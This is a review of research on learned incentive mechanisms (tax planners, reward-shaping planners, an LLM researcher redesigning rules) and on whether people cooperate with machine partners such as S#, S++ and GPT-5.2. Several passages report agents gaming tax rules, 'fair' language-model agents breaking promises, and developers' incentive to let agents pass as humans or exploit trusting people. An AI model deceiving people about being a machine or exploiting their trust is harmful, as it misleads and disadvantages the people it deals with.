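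The planner in these runs could create new reward. When Baumann and colleagues allowed it only to move reward from one player to the other, mutual cooperation fell slightly in the prisoner's dilemma, to 91.4 per cent, and stayed at about 99 per cent in Chicken. In the stag hunt it averaged 69.2 per cent, with a spread consistent with seven successful runs and three complete failures. This is probably because the planner needs to make mutual defection worse for both players, which it can't do if whatever it takes from one goes to the other.

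The planner also used the exact relationship between each player's policy and expected reward. When it estimated this relationship from play instead, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 per cent, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31.

Baumann later reported that the method also produced cooperation among ten players in a prisoner's dilemma, but he called his results in Coins "mixed". In five training runs of 250,000 episodes each, the players cooperated to some extent but never consistently. In one run, a player ended up worse off than if both had taken every coin they could. Baumann suggested that the planner may have rewarded or punished players for taking coins of any colour, instead of teaching them to leave each other's coins alone.

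### Learning from the agents' response

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces MetaGrad, which adapts LIO, a method in which agents learned to reward each other, for use by a central planner. Like LIO, MetaGrad lets the agents learn instead of predicting their next learning update. It then traces the group's welfare in the next episode back through the agents' updates to the incentives that caused them. Researchers call the result a meta-gradient because it is a gradient taken through another learner's gradient step.

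MetaGrad reached the best possible result in Escape Room, both with five agents, where two had to pull a lever, and with ten agents, where five had to. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, it rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other collected apples. Yang and colleagues also extended Baumann's look-ahead method to Escape Room, but it became numerically unstable.

An ordinary reinforcement learner in the planner's place failed in both games. In Escape Room, pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1, so an incentive of 0.9 achieves no more than an incentive of 0, and the planner can't tell that it is close to the right amount. Even if it happens to offer enough, ordinary training doesn't credit the incentive for the later benefit. Only one run in eight succeeded, and it used the same random seed that the researchers had used to choose the planner's settings.

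### Taxes in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train the best-known learned planner, which sets income taxes in a simulated economy of four or ten agents. The agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. Working takes effort, and some agents earn more per house than others. Each episode lasts ten tax years. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every year and divides the revenue equally among the agents at the end of it.

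As in classical mechanism design, the planner lacks some of the agents' private information. It observes their trades but not their skills, so it can't order the most skilled agents to build more. It also can't share out all income equally without discouraging work. If an hour's work earns 10 coins and takes effort equivalent to losing 4, an agent will work when it keeps all 10 coins but not when it keeps only a quarter of them.

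Both the agents and the planner learn, which makes training unstable. A change in taxes changes how much the agents should work, and their response changes which taxes are best. Agents that face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything may also give up working. Zheng and colleagues therefore gradually introduced a penalty for effort, and later gradually introduced taxes. They started with random tax rates so that the agents learned to respond to many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise.

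They compared the planner with a formula derived by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy of 100 agents who each make one decision, where the formula should be optimal, the planner set nearly the same taxes. The planner did better in the larger simulation. With four agents, it scored 8 per cent higher on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer agents, and 12 per cent higher on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

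The formula went wrong because it assumes people respond to tax independently of one another. In the simulation, a higher rate on large incomes made the best builder buy less wood and stone, which reduced the earnings of poor agents who never paid that rate. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers had searched for the version of the formula that gave the highest welfare in the simulation.

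### Agents that game the tax

High earners in the simulation also avoided some of the tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 per cent on everything else. An agent that earns 120 coins in each of two years pays 44 a year, or 88 in total. If it earns 240 in one year and nothing in the next, it pays only 72. High earners didn't do this under a schedule modelled on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income and uneven income tends to be taxed more.

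The planner's advantage over the formula already accounts for this gaming, because the planner trained with agents that were free to do it. This is a strength of learning the rules and the responses together, but the planner can prepare only for tricks that the simulation permits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax systems depends on the agents having no responses outside the modelled actions. For example, if a trade association fined buyers whose forecasts exceeded their later orders, a purchasing agent could order everything it had forecast and resell the surplus. A planner trained in a simulation without resale would never have encountered this tactic.

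### A less favourable retest

Yang and colleagues rebuilt the main parts of the AI Economist, but their version did not end up with higher welfare than the US-style rates, even when taxes were introduced gradually. They suspect that introducing a planner partway through training can do more harm than good when its settings are hard to tune. However, they worked from the published description, used a smaller map and episodes a tenth as long, and did only four training runs. They were also comparing the system with their own method. The retest suggests that the original gains depend on careful tuning, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

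MetaGrad did better than both the rebuilt system and the US-style rates without phasing taxes in. With agents that had first trained in an untaxed economy, it beat the US-style rates in three of four runs. One of these runs shows how a short-term effect can look like success. The planner first put high taxes on skilled agents, which made incomes almost equal and raised measured welfare to a peak at episode 1,300. The agents then learned that earning more was pointless, and production collapsed by about episode 8,900. The planner eventually lowered some rates, and production recovered. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but the members of a real association would have had to live through the collapse.

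Neither set of tax experiments provides much evidence about social dilemmas. Yang and colleagues note that the simulated economy isn't known to be one. Its agents earn something under almost any tax, so an ordinary planner always gets some feedback, unlike in Escape Room. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, a 2021 follow-up by the simulation's developers, describes the work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its policies for actual use.

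### Incentives for surviving a shock

A planner's goal may be less to maximize short-term returns than to help a shared resource survive bad luck. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) learned incentives for this purpose in a small version of Harvest with two agents and 16 apples.

The researchers recorded 500 games between agents that moved at random, and removed apples halfway through each one. They scored each game's resilience by comparing it with an undisturbed game on apples eaten, apples left, inequality and how long agents went without food. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four scores, so one low score reduces it sharply. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. From pairs of games, a program learned a reward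 function that gives the more resilient game the higher total reward. The researchers added this reward to each agent's own reward for eating and trained new agents on the sum.

In 500 test games with three kinds of disruption, the new agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of games, much less often than ordinary self-interested learners, and ate more in total. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of the self-interested learners, but not significantly higher than that of agents trained with QMIX, the central method described earlier. In a larger world with four agents, they ate the last apple in 6 of 50 games, compared with 25 for self-interested learners, but the difference in average resilience wasn't statistically significant.

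Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose this reward from 27 versions. It relied on six hand-designed features, such as the number of apples near each agent. Some of the rejected versions scored well on resilience because the agents hardly ate. Calculating the resilience score also requires a full view of the game and the exact time of the disruption.

These agents were no longer purely selfish, because the developer had changed their goals. To get the same effect from agents with separate owners, a planner would have to pay the extra reward in money. Owners could then leave their agents' goals unchanged, but someone would have to fund the payments.

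### An automated researcher designs the rules

Language models have made another kind of planner possible. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) started with a system in which one language model writes a program to play Cleanup and revises it based on the results. He then had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, act as a researcher and redesign this system. The second model could change the first model's instructions, feedback and tools, and it kept only changes that raised a chosen measure of welfare.

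In some runs that measure was the group's total reward, and in others it was the reward of the worst-off agent. Average results with ten agents were:

| Model writing the program | Welfare measure | Group reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original system | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Group total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
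| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original system | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Group total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

When the researcher model optimised for the group's total reward, it assigned some agents to clean permanently. Firing the cleaning beam reduces an agent's reward by 1, so these agents ended with rewards far below zero. When it optimised for the worst-off agent's reward, it added an explicit way of sharing the work in all four runs. Three used a rota, and the fourth had everyone switch between cleaning and eating at the same time. With Gemini, optimising for the worst-off agent reduced the group's total reward by only about 1 per cent. The size of this reduction is uncertain because there were only two runs for each combination of model and measure, but the difference in the rules was consistent.

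However, a single program controlled all ten agents. Gallego acknowledges that cooperation here isn't an equilibrium among self-interested agents. If each agent had a separate owner, one owner could delete the line that sends their agent to clean and still collect apples while the other nine agents kept to the rota. A planner could use the good division of labour that the researcher model found, but would still have to fine those who skipped their turn.

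### What the planner must know

The methods that work best in social dilemmas also need the most information about the agents. Both Baumann's planner and MetaGrad use the agents' policy parameters and learning steps, which competing developers would have good reason to hide. Both groups suggest modelling the agents from their behaviour instead, but neither tested this in the experiments described here. The AI Economist can work without this access, but an ordinary learner of this type failed in Escape Room and Cleanup. The planner would also need some model of the seven human buyers, and only experiments with people can show whether incentives tuned on simulated buyers would suit them.

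Private needs are a harder problem. The auction for the spare batch gets buyers to reveal what it is worth to them, but learned planners mostly don't try to do this. Yang and colleagues argue that truthful reporting is often irrelevant in simulations, where everyone may know the payoffs or an agent's preferences may change with the incentives. Truthful reporting is central to the forecasting problem because, as with contracts, only a factory's owner knows its real needs. A learned fine would have to depend on something the planner can observe, and the agents would adapt their behavior to it.

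### Whose measure of welfare

People also have to choose what the planner maximises. Gallego's runs that maximised total reward succeeded on that measure, but the worst-off agent lost over 190 points. In the AI Economist's economy, the Saez formula always did better than the US-style taxes on the measure that favours poorer agents, but often did worse on equality times productivity. MetaGrad's taxes left incomes less equal than the US-style rates did, yet the least skilled agents earned more, so a planner set to maximise equality itself would reject a change that made the poorest better off.

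The twelve manufacturers would have similar disagreements. If the association maximised total savings, it might send scarce parts to the largest factories every time. Small manufacturers would prefer a rule that protected whoever waits longest. Members that expected to lose under either rule might leave the association if they could. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and use the AI's results to hide that choice. They recommend that anyone who bases a policy on such a simulation let others inspect its code.

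## Do people cooperate with machines that cooperate?

The association would need few fines if the seven human buyers answered the software agents' honest forecasts with honest ones. Developers could then focus on building agents that cooperate and reciprocate. But if people exploit a cooperative machine, its owner will want contracts, payments or fines instead. Researchers have mostly studied this by paying people to play short games with a program, and the results vary a lot with the conditions.

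### An algorithm that could talk

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017 preprint, published in 2018) first compared 25 algorithms for repeated two-player games. The best, S++, did well with other algorithms but didn't consistently establish cooperation with people. People in the same studies did no better with each other.

The researchers suspected that S++ needed a way to exchange messages. It chooses among ready-made strategies, called experts, which are simple enough to describe in words. They therefore added messages and named the result S#. S# computes its experts from the game's description and then repeats four steps:

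1. It keeps the experts whose highest expected payoff reaches its aspiration level, an estimate of the average payoff it can achieve.
2. Among these, it looks for experts that fit the plan its partner last proposed.
3. It picks one, follows it for several rounds and sends messages based on it.
4. It adjusts the aspiration level according to the average payoff in those rounds.

Suppose the aspiration level starts at 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation in the first section's prisoner's dilemma. An expert that always defects is guaranteed only 1, so S# does not select it. If the partner keeps defecting, S#'s average payoff falls, and the aspiration level follows until S# can select that expert.

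Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played three games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#. The interface hid the partner's identity. In some conditions, players could also send messages before each round, chosen from a fixed list of 19. People seldom established cooperation with S# or with each other when they couldn't send messages. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair when they could. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, even though S# sent more threats and people sent more praise.

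Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people did. Many people broke off established cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share didn't keep their word. S# usually did what it had announced because its messages came from the strategy it was about to play. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if the people had been as loyal and honest.

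A program can therefore reach human levels of cooperation within a few rounds. But the participants didn't know whether they were playing with a program, and knowing might have changed how they played.

### Telling people what they are playing with

Some of the same researchers tested this in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half with another person and half with S++, the version without messages. In each half, they told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. This separates the effect of how a partner plays from the effect of what people believe the partner to be.

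Participants cooperated 46 per cent of the time with the program and 41 per cent with people. The program's advantage came mostly from later rounds, because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with the program held steady. But participants who believed they were playing with a program cooperated less throughout, whether or not they were right. Telling participants they were playing with a program lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated the program's advantage.

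People's beliefs about whether their partner was a machine had no significant effect on their first move. They did affect people's moves in the second and third rounds, even when the partner had made the same moves, so people seem to have responded less generously to moves they attributed to a machine. The program, S++, may have made this worse as it learned. Its aspiration level fell as people defected, and fell further when people knew they were playing with a program. S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation when its aspiration level is lower.

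Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the program like a human. This made essentially no difference, although in the main experiment people who cooperated more tended to earn more.

If disclosure reduces cooperation this much, developers have a reason to let their agents pass as people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think this could be acceptable only if the people affected agreed to it as a general policy, since asking them at the time would reveal that they were dealing with a machine.

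### People who expect cooperation and defect anyway

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish, or because they mind exploiting them less. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish these explanations through nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. Participants played each game once, without communicating, and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The AI agents imitated how people had played. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do.

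In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first. A point was worth two cents. The results of this and three other games were:

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate |
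|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant, so distrust doesn't explain the lower cooperation. A desire to beat machines doesn't explain it well either. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator puts a player ahead of the partner but lowers the player's own payoff, and few people did it. People cooperated significantly less with AI agents only in games where exploiting a cooperator raised the player's own payoff.

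The Trust result is strong. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker, because each group had only about 100 people and Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

The ninth experiment tested whether people repay a favour. In the Reciprocity game, the second player can take a risk that only helps the first player. The first player then either shares the proceeds equally or keeps everything. Of the first players who received this favour from a person, 43 per cent shared, compared with 22 per cent of those who received it from an AI agent. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI agent.

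People may feel no guilt about exploiting a machine because it has no use for money. In some of the repeat experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants that the agent earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But taking money from an institution may feel different from taking it from another buyer. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a later comparison of the United States and Japan, found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants treated both alike.

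### Playing the same program repeatedly

A purchasing agent would meet the same human buyers every few weeks, so they could learn how it behaves. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some participants played with each other, and others played with programs that each acted on behalf of a person.

In single rounds, participants were as likely to cooperate with a program as with a person, but in repeated games they were less likely to cooperate with programs. "Exploiting the partner", which means defecting while expecting the other to cooperate, was also more common with programs, even though there was a human counterpart behind each one. A company therefore can't assume that people will treat its agent as they would treat one of its employees.

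However, the programs acted as a human would, so the study provides little evidence of how people would treat an agent built to reward cooperation and explain what it will do next. Its results also conflict with those of Karpus and colleagues, who found exploitation in single rounds, whereas the Spanish participants showed it only in repeated games.

How a program plays also seems to affect whether people cooperate with it. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with learning algorithms that either mimicked humans or maximised profit, and cooperation depended on which kind they faced. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised profit, which suggests that they adjusted to the incentives it created.

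### Partners that can hold a conversation

Language models can discuss the game in ordinary sentences, whereas S# could send only 19 messages. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 1,152 people played with selfish, cooperative or fair language-model agents. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people do with each other. The fair agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game, as people do. An agent designed to be as obliging as possible may therefore get less cooperation from people than a fair one.

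The earlier experiments had left out an important combination. S# could send messages but participants didn't know what it was, while the disclosed S++ couldn't send any. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested a partner that was openly an AI and could chat. In their laboratory, 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with another person. After every round, the game continued with a probability of 80 per cent, so it lasted five rounds on average. The participants' cooperation rates were:

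| Partner | Free-form chat | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Once, before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and the effect didn't fade over the seven games. With chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with another person. Cooperation was 8 points higher with the AI, but this difference was borderline statistically significant and no longer detectable in the last three games.

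These results may reflect self-interest more than goodwill towards the machine. Each player got 30 points for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, and a lone defector got 37. GPT-5.2 played roughly like tit-for-tat, so someone who always cooperated with it would expect 5 × 30 = 150 points per game, compared with 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 for someone who always defected. A selfish player who understood how GPT-5.2 played would therefore cooperate. This differs from the Trust game, where the second player could take the larger payoff without consequences.

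Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one exchange was enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and followed the rule it had stated. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first, and GPT-5.2 then punished for longer than people did.

People also seemed to use different strategies with GPT-5.2 than with other people. When they could chat every round, tit-for-tat best described 40 per cent of them with another person and none with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation best described 15 per cent with a person and 40 per cent with GPT-5.2. These estimates are uncertain, because an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player behave identically until someone defects. If they are right, people were less guarded with the AI, and an owner could take advantage of that by instructing an agent to maximise profit.

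The experiment had no group in which people played each other without chat, so it can't show whether conversation removed a bias against machines or whether no such bias existed. An earlier study, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), supports the idea that keeping promises matters more than being human. About 60 to 80 per cent of its participants cooperated when their partner, whether a person or an AI, proposed cooperation and kept its word. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise concludes that in mixed groups, members' behaviour, rather than their identity, drives cooperation.

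### When somebody else may be using AI

Human buyers may also meet people who let a language model advise them or decide for them. In a large preregistered online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. According to *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), this happened only when the researchers disclosed ChatGPT's role, not when participants were uncertain about it.

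In a working paper from the universities of Bonn and Cologne, Atella-Suri and Kube found an effect even when people had only been told that others might use AI. Groups of four played a public goods game once. Each member had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every contributed token paid 0.4 to each of the four. They compared participants in groups where no one could use AI with participants who couldn't use it themselves but knew that others in their group might.

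Contributions averaged 9.53 tokens in the first case and 7.39 in the second, a fall of 22 per cent. The paper gives 29 per cent, which is the difference divided by the lower figure. People still made all the final decisions, and no one knew whether any group member had really consulted AI.

In the second game, which rewards coordination, each of the four players chooses how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project, and the payoff depends on the smallest contribution. Effort fell here too, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. The researchers had expected it to rise, because AI advice might help others see that everyone gains from high effort, making high effort feel safer. Instead, participants expected less effort from others and felt more socially distant from group members who might use AI.

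In both games, the share of participants willing to match what others did was about the same as before. AI may therefore have lowered cooperation by making people more pessimistic about each other, without making them less willing to reciprocate. If so, a buyer who had seen several rounds of honest forecasts might regain some confidence. Participants played each game only once, so the results can't show whether that would happen. Everyone also played the coordination game second, so some of the pessimism may have carried over from the first game.

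### Simulated people and imitating agents

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026) models what would happen if AI agents replaced some members of a group. All the people in it are simulated. Each has a probability of contributing, and over thousands of generations, natural selection favours whatever probability earns the most.

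Contributions go into a fund like the earlier one, which here multiplies them by r for a group of five. Each person gets back r/5 of their own contribution, so contributing pays only if r is at least 5. Hintze and Adami tried three policies:

- When all AI agents had to contribute, total contributions rose but the simulated people were no more willing to contribute than before, because each still got back only r/5.
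- When people controlled the agents around them, they evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money.
- When the agents copied the person they were playing with, people began contributing at much lower values of r.

The second result depends on the model's assumption that an agent bears the cost of its own contribution, so the person controlling it benefits for free. A person who had to pay for the agent's contributions would have the same reason to withhold those as to withhold their own.

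The third policy works because contributing now also brings in the agents' contributions. If a proportion ρ of a person's k neighbours are agents that copy that person, contributing pays when

r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

With four neighbours, two of them agents, the threshold falls from 5 to 1.67. Each of the seven human buyers has eleven fellow members, five of them agents, so the threshold falls from 12 to 2. The earlier fund triples contributions, so a buyer who contributes 1 gets back 0.25 if the agents ignore the contribution and 1.5 if all five copy it.

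But each game in the model is set up from one person's point of view, and all the agents copy that person. Five purchasing agents can't copy seven buyers who make different choices. The agents would also need to know what each buyer had done, and a buyer's exaggeration is usually hidden. The model shows why reciprocity changes incentives when unconditional cooperation doesn't, but not whether real people would notice the difference or respond to it.

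### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these experiments combines current AI systems, disclosed identity, real stakes and long interaction. The Spanish study had repeated play and a human behind each program, but its programs acted as a human would, and current AI systems may play differently. Anwar and Georgalos used a capable model, but each game lasted only about five rounds. The length of play could matter a great deal, since people facing extortionate programs gave in only when they had hundreds of rounds to learn and knew their partner was a program.

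A better experiment would pair each participant with another person, an agent that always cooperates or an agent that reciprocates, and would tell them which. Letting only half of each group chat would supply the comparison that Anwar and Georgalos lacked. Every agent would play for a named person who kept its earnings, so exploiting the agent would take money from a person. If each participant made a single choice, each group would need about 390 people to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Repeated choices by the same people would add information, but less than the same number of choices by different people.

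The researchers could also announce the last round in advance. A person who still cooperates in that round can't be doing so for fear of retaliation. If people treated the disclosed agents as well as they treated each other in that round, developers would have good reason to rely on cooperative agents. If people cooperated only while the agent could still retaliate, reciprocity would be enough for dealings that both sides can observe, but not for the forecasts, because an agent can't retaliate against an exaggeration it doesn't detect.

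## Do incentives learned from simulated people work on real people?

If the seven human buyers don't forecast honestly of their own accord, the trade association will need bonuses and fines that work on people. The planners described earlier learned their incentives with artificial agents alone. People can't easily take those agents' place in training, because a planner has to try many thousands of rules, most of them bad, and every trial would cost time and money. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead trained planners with imitations of people, in four steps:

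1. People play a game for money under a few simple rules, and the researchers record their choices.
2. The researchers train models to behave as those people did.
3. A planner sets the rules for the models in simulated games and learns which rules raise a chosen measure of success.
4. New participants play under the learned rules and under some comparison rules.

The researchers can then add the new games to their records and repeat the process. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this approach alongside learned auctions and taxes.

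### Sharing the proceeds of an investment

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked how a group should divide money it has earned together. In each round, four players receive coins and choose how many to put into a fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player, the "head", gets 10 coins per round. The other three, the "tails", all get the same number, from 2 to 10 depending on the group.

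The researchers compared their planner with three hand-written rules. The egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so 2 coins out of 4 count as much as 5 out of 10. Suppose the tails have 4 coins each and contribute them all. The players then end the round with these amounts:

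| Rule | If the head contributes everything | If the head contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Head 8.8, each tail 8.8 | Head 14.8, each tail 4.8 |
| Libertarian | Head 16, each tail 6.4 | Head 10, each tail 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Head 8.8, each tail 8.8 | Head 10, each tail 6.4 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the head a reason to contribute, but the tails gain nothing when the head contributes. In an experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under the egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule with unequal coins, the tails learned to contribute more, but the head's contributions did not change much.

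To find a better rule, the researchers trained neural networks on about 4,000 pilot records to predict how much a player would contribute next. These simulated players also voted between rules based on the ratio of their payout to their coins, which had best predicted people's votes in the pilot games. A payout of 2 coins counted five times as much to a player with 2 coins as to one with 10. The planner therefore needed the fewest coins to win the votes of the poorer players, who were also the majority.

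New groups then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again. The votes set the probability that each rule would govern four more paid rounds. The planner won against every rival:

| Rival | Votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian rule | 66% |
| Libertarian rule | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| Planner trained with simulated reward-maximisers | 57% |
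| Trained human referees | 62% |

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It did best against the liberal egalitarian rule, with 64.5 per cent of the vote, when all four players had 10 coins. The liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical in that case, so the learned rule's lead can't come from compensating poorer players. People may have liked its harsher treatment of free-riders. Under the most unequal conditions, the learned rule got 47.4 per cent, which is not reliably different from a tie.

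The fourth rival shows why the imitation mattered. It trained in the same way, but with simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings. When the coins were unequal, it paid mainly the tails. Real heads soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off, including the tails. When the coins were equal, people had no clear preference between the two planners.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They penalised heads less often and gave tails too little credit for contributing generously. They had far less practice than the planner but, unlike the planner, could remember earlier rounds. The researchers tested them only in groups where the tails had 4 coins.

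### Keeping a common pool alive

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a pool that players could exhaust, unlike the investment game, where a bad round did not reduce the money available for the next one. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner allocates some of it to four players, who decide how much to keep. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent and goes back into the pool. Starting from a full pool, the players can keep 29 per cent of each allocation indefinitely, a total of 57 units per round, or keep everything and get 200 units once.

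With equal allocations, returning 1 unit adds 1.4 to the pool, but the player who returned it gets back only a quarter of that, 0.35, in the next round. Proportional allocation removes the temptation to keep the unit by dividing the pool according to what each player last returned. However, it works much like grim trigger, because a player who returns nothing once receives nothing afterwards and so can never return anything again.

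The researchers trained imitation players on 537 games, then trained a planner to maximise the total that these players kept over 40 rounds. They tested the planner and three hand-written rules on 40 groups each:

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
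| Planner | 65% | About 36% |

The planner's groups earned about 150 per cent more in total than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the other three rules. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, was just over 0.2 in the planner's groups and just under 0.4 in the proportional groups.

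The planner shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured players who would replenish it when it was low. It typically cut off players who returned nothing, kept them out for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Lerer and Peysakhovich had built a similar mixture of limited punishment and forgiveness into their agents by hand, whereas the planner learned it by trial and error. Because the planner controlled the allocations, it could also punish one player without hurting the others.

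### Moving people around a network

A planner can also influence cooperation without controlling anyone's money. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, placed 16 people in a network. In each of 15 rounds, each player either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against all of them. Cooperating cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.10, the same ratio as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma. The planner then recommended links to add or remove, and players could accept or refuse.

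The simulated people in this study were much simpler than neural networks. Each one's probability of cooperating depended on a randomly drawn disposition to cooperate, how many neighbours it had, and how many of them were cooperating. The researchers fitted these relationships, and the probability of accepting a recommendation, to data from people playing under the comparison rules.

About 70 per cent of people cooperated in the first round. By the last round, the differences were large:

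| Recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separate defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking links between two defectors. Early in the game, it also linked many defectors to cooperators, but later it broke more of these links. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated, while cooperators had many neighbours. McKee and colleagues checked whether the planner had succeeded just by creating more links. When they made the network as dense as possible, cooperation fell sharply.

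Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators throughout, even with the planner, so people probably cooperated partly out of fairness or conformity. This is a serious limitation for mixed populations, because a self-interested purchasing agent has no such motives and would keep defecting among helpful neighbours. The method may therefore work on the seven human buyers and fail on the five software agents. All the players in these three studies were people, so no planner was tested on a mixed group.

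The learned planner's lead over hand-designed methods is also less certain than it appears in the table. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, compared several strategies in experiments with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Cooperation rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent when agents changed the links between people. The agents followed hand-written instructions and used only local information. McKee and colleagues drew on this work for the idea of separating defectors from cooperators. However, the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Shirado and Christakis put their agents inside the network as extra members.

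### Simple rules drawn from the planners

A trade association might not want a neural network to decide its members' fines. Both later studies tested whether a rule people could read would work as well.

For the common pool, the researchers wrote a rule that mixes equal and proportional allocation according to the size of the pool, R:

player's allocation = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's share of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)²²

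They chose the exponent, 22, by trying many values on the imitation players. Because the exponent is so high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round is offered 50 units if the pool is at 200, but 15 at 190, 4 at 180 and almost nothing at 150. Excluded players therefore return to the game when the pool has enough for them to take a real part.

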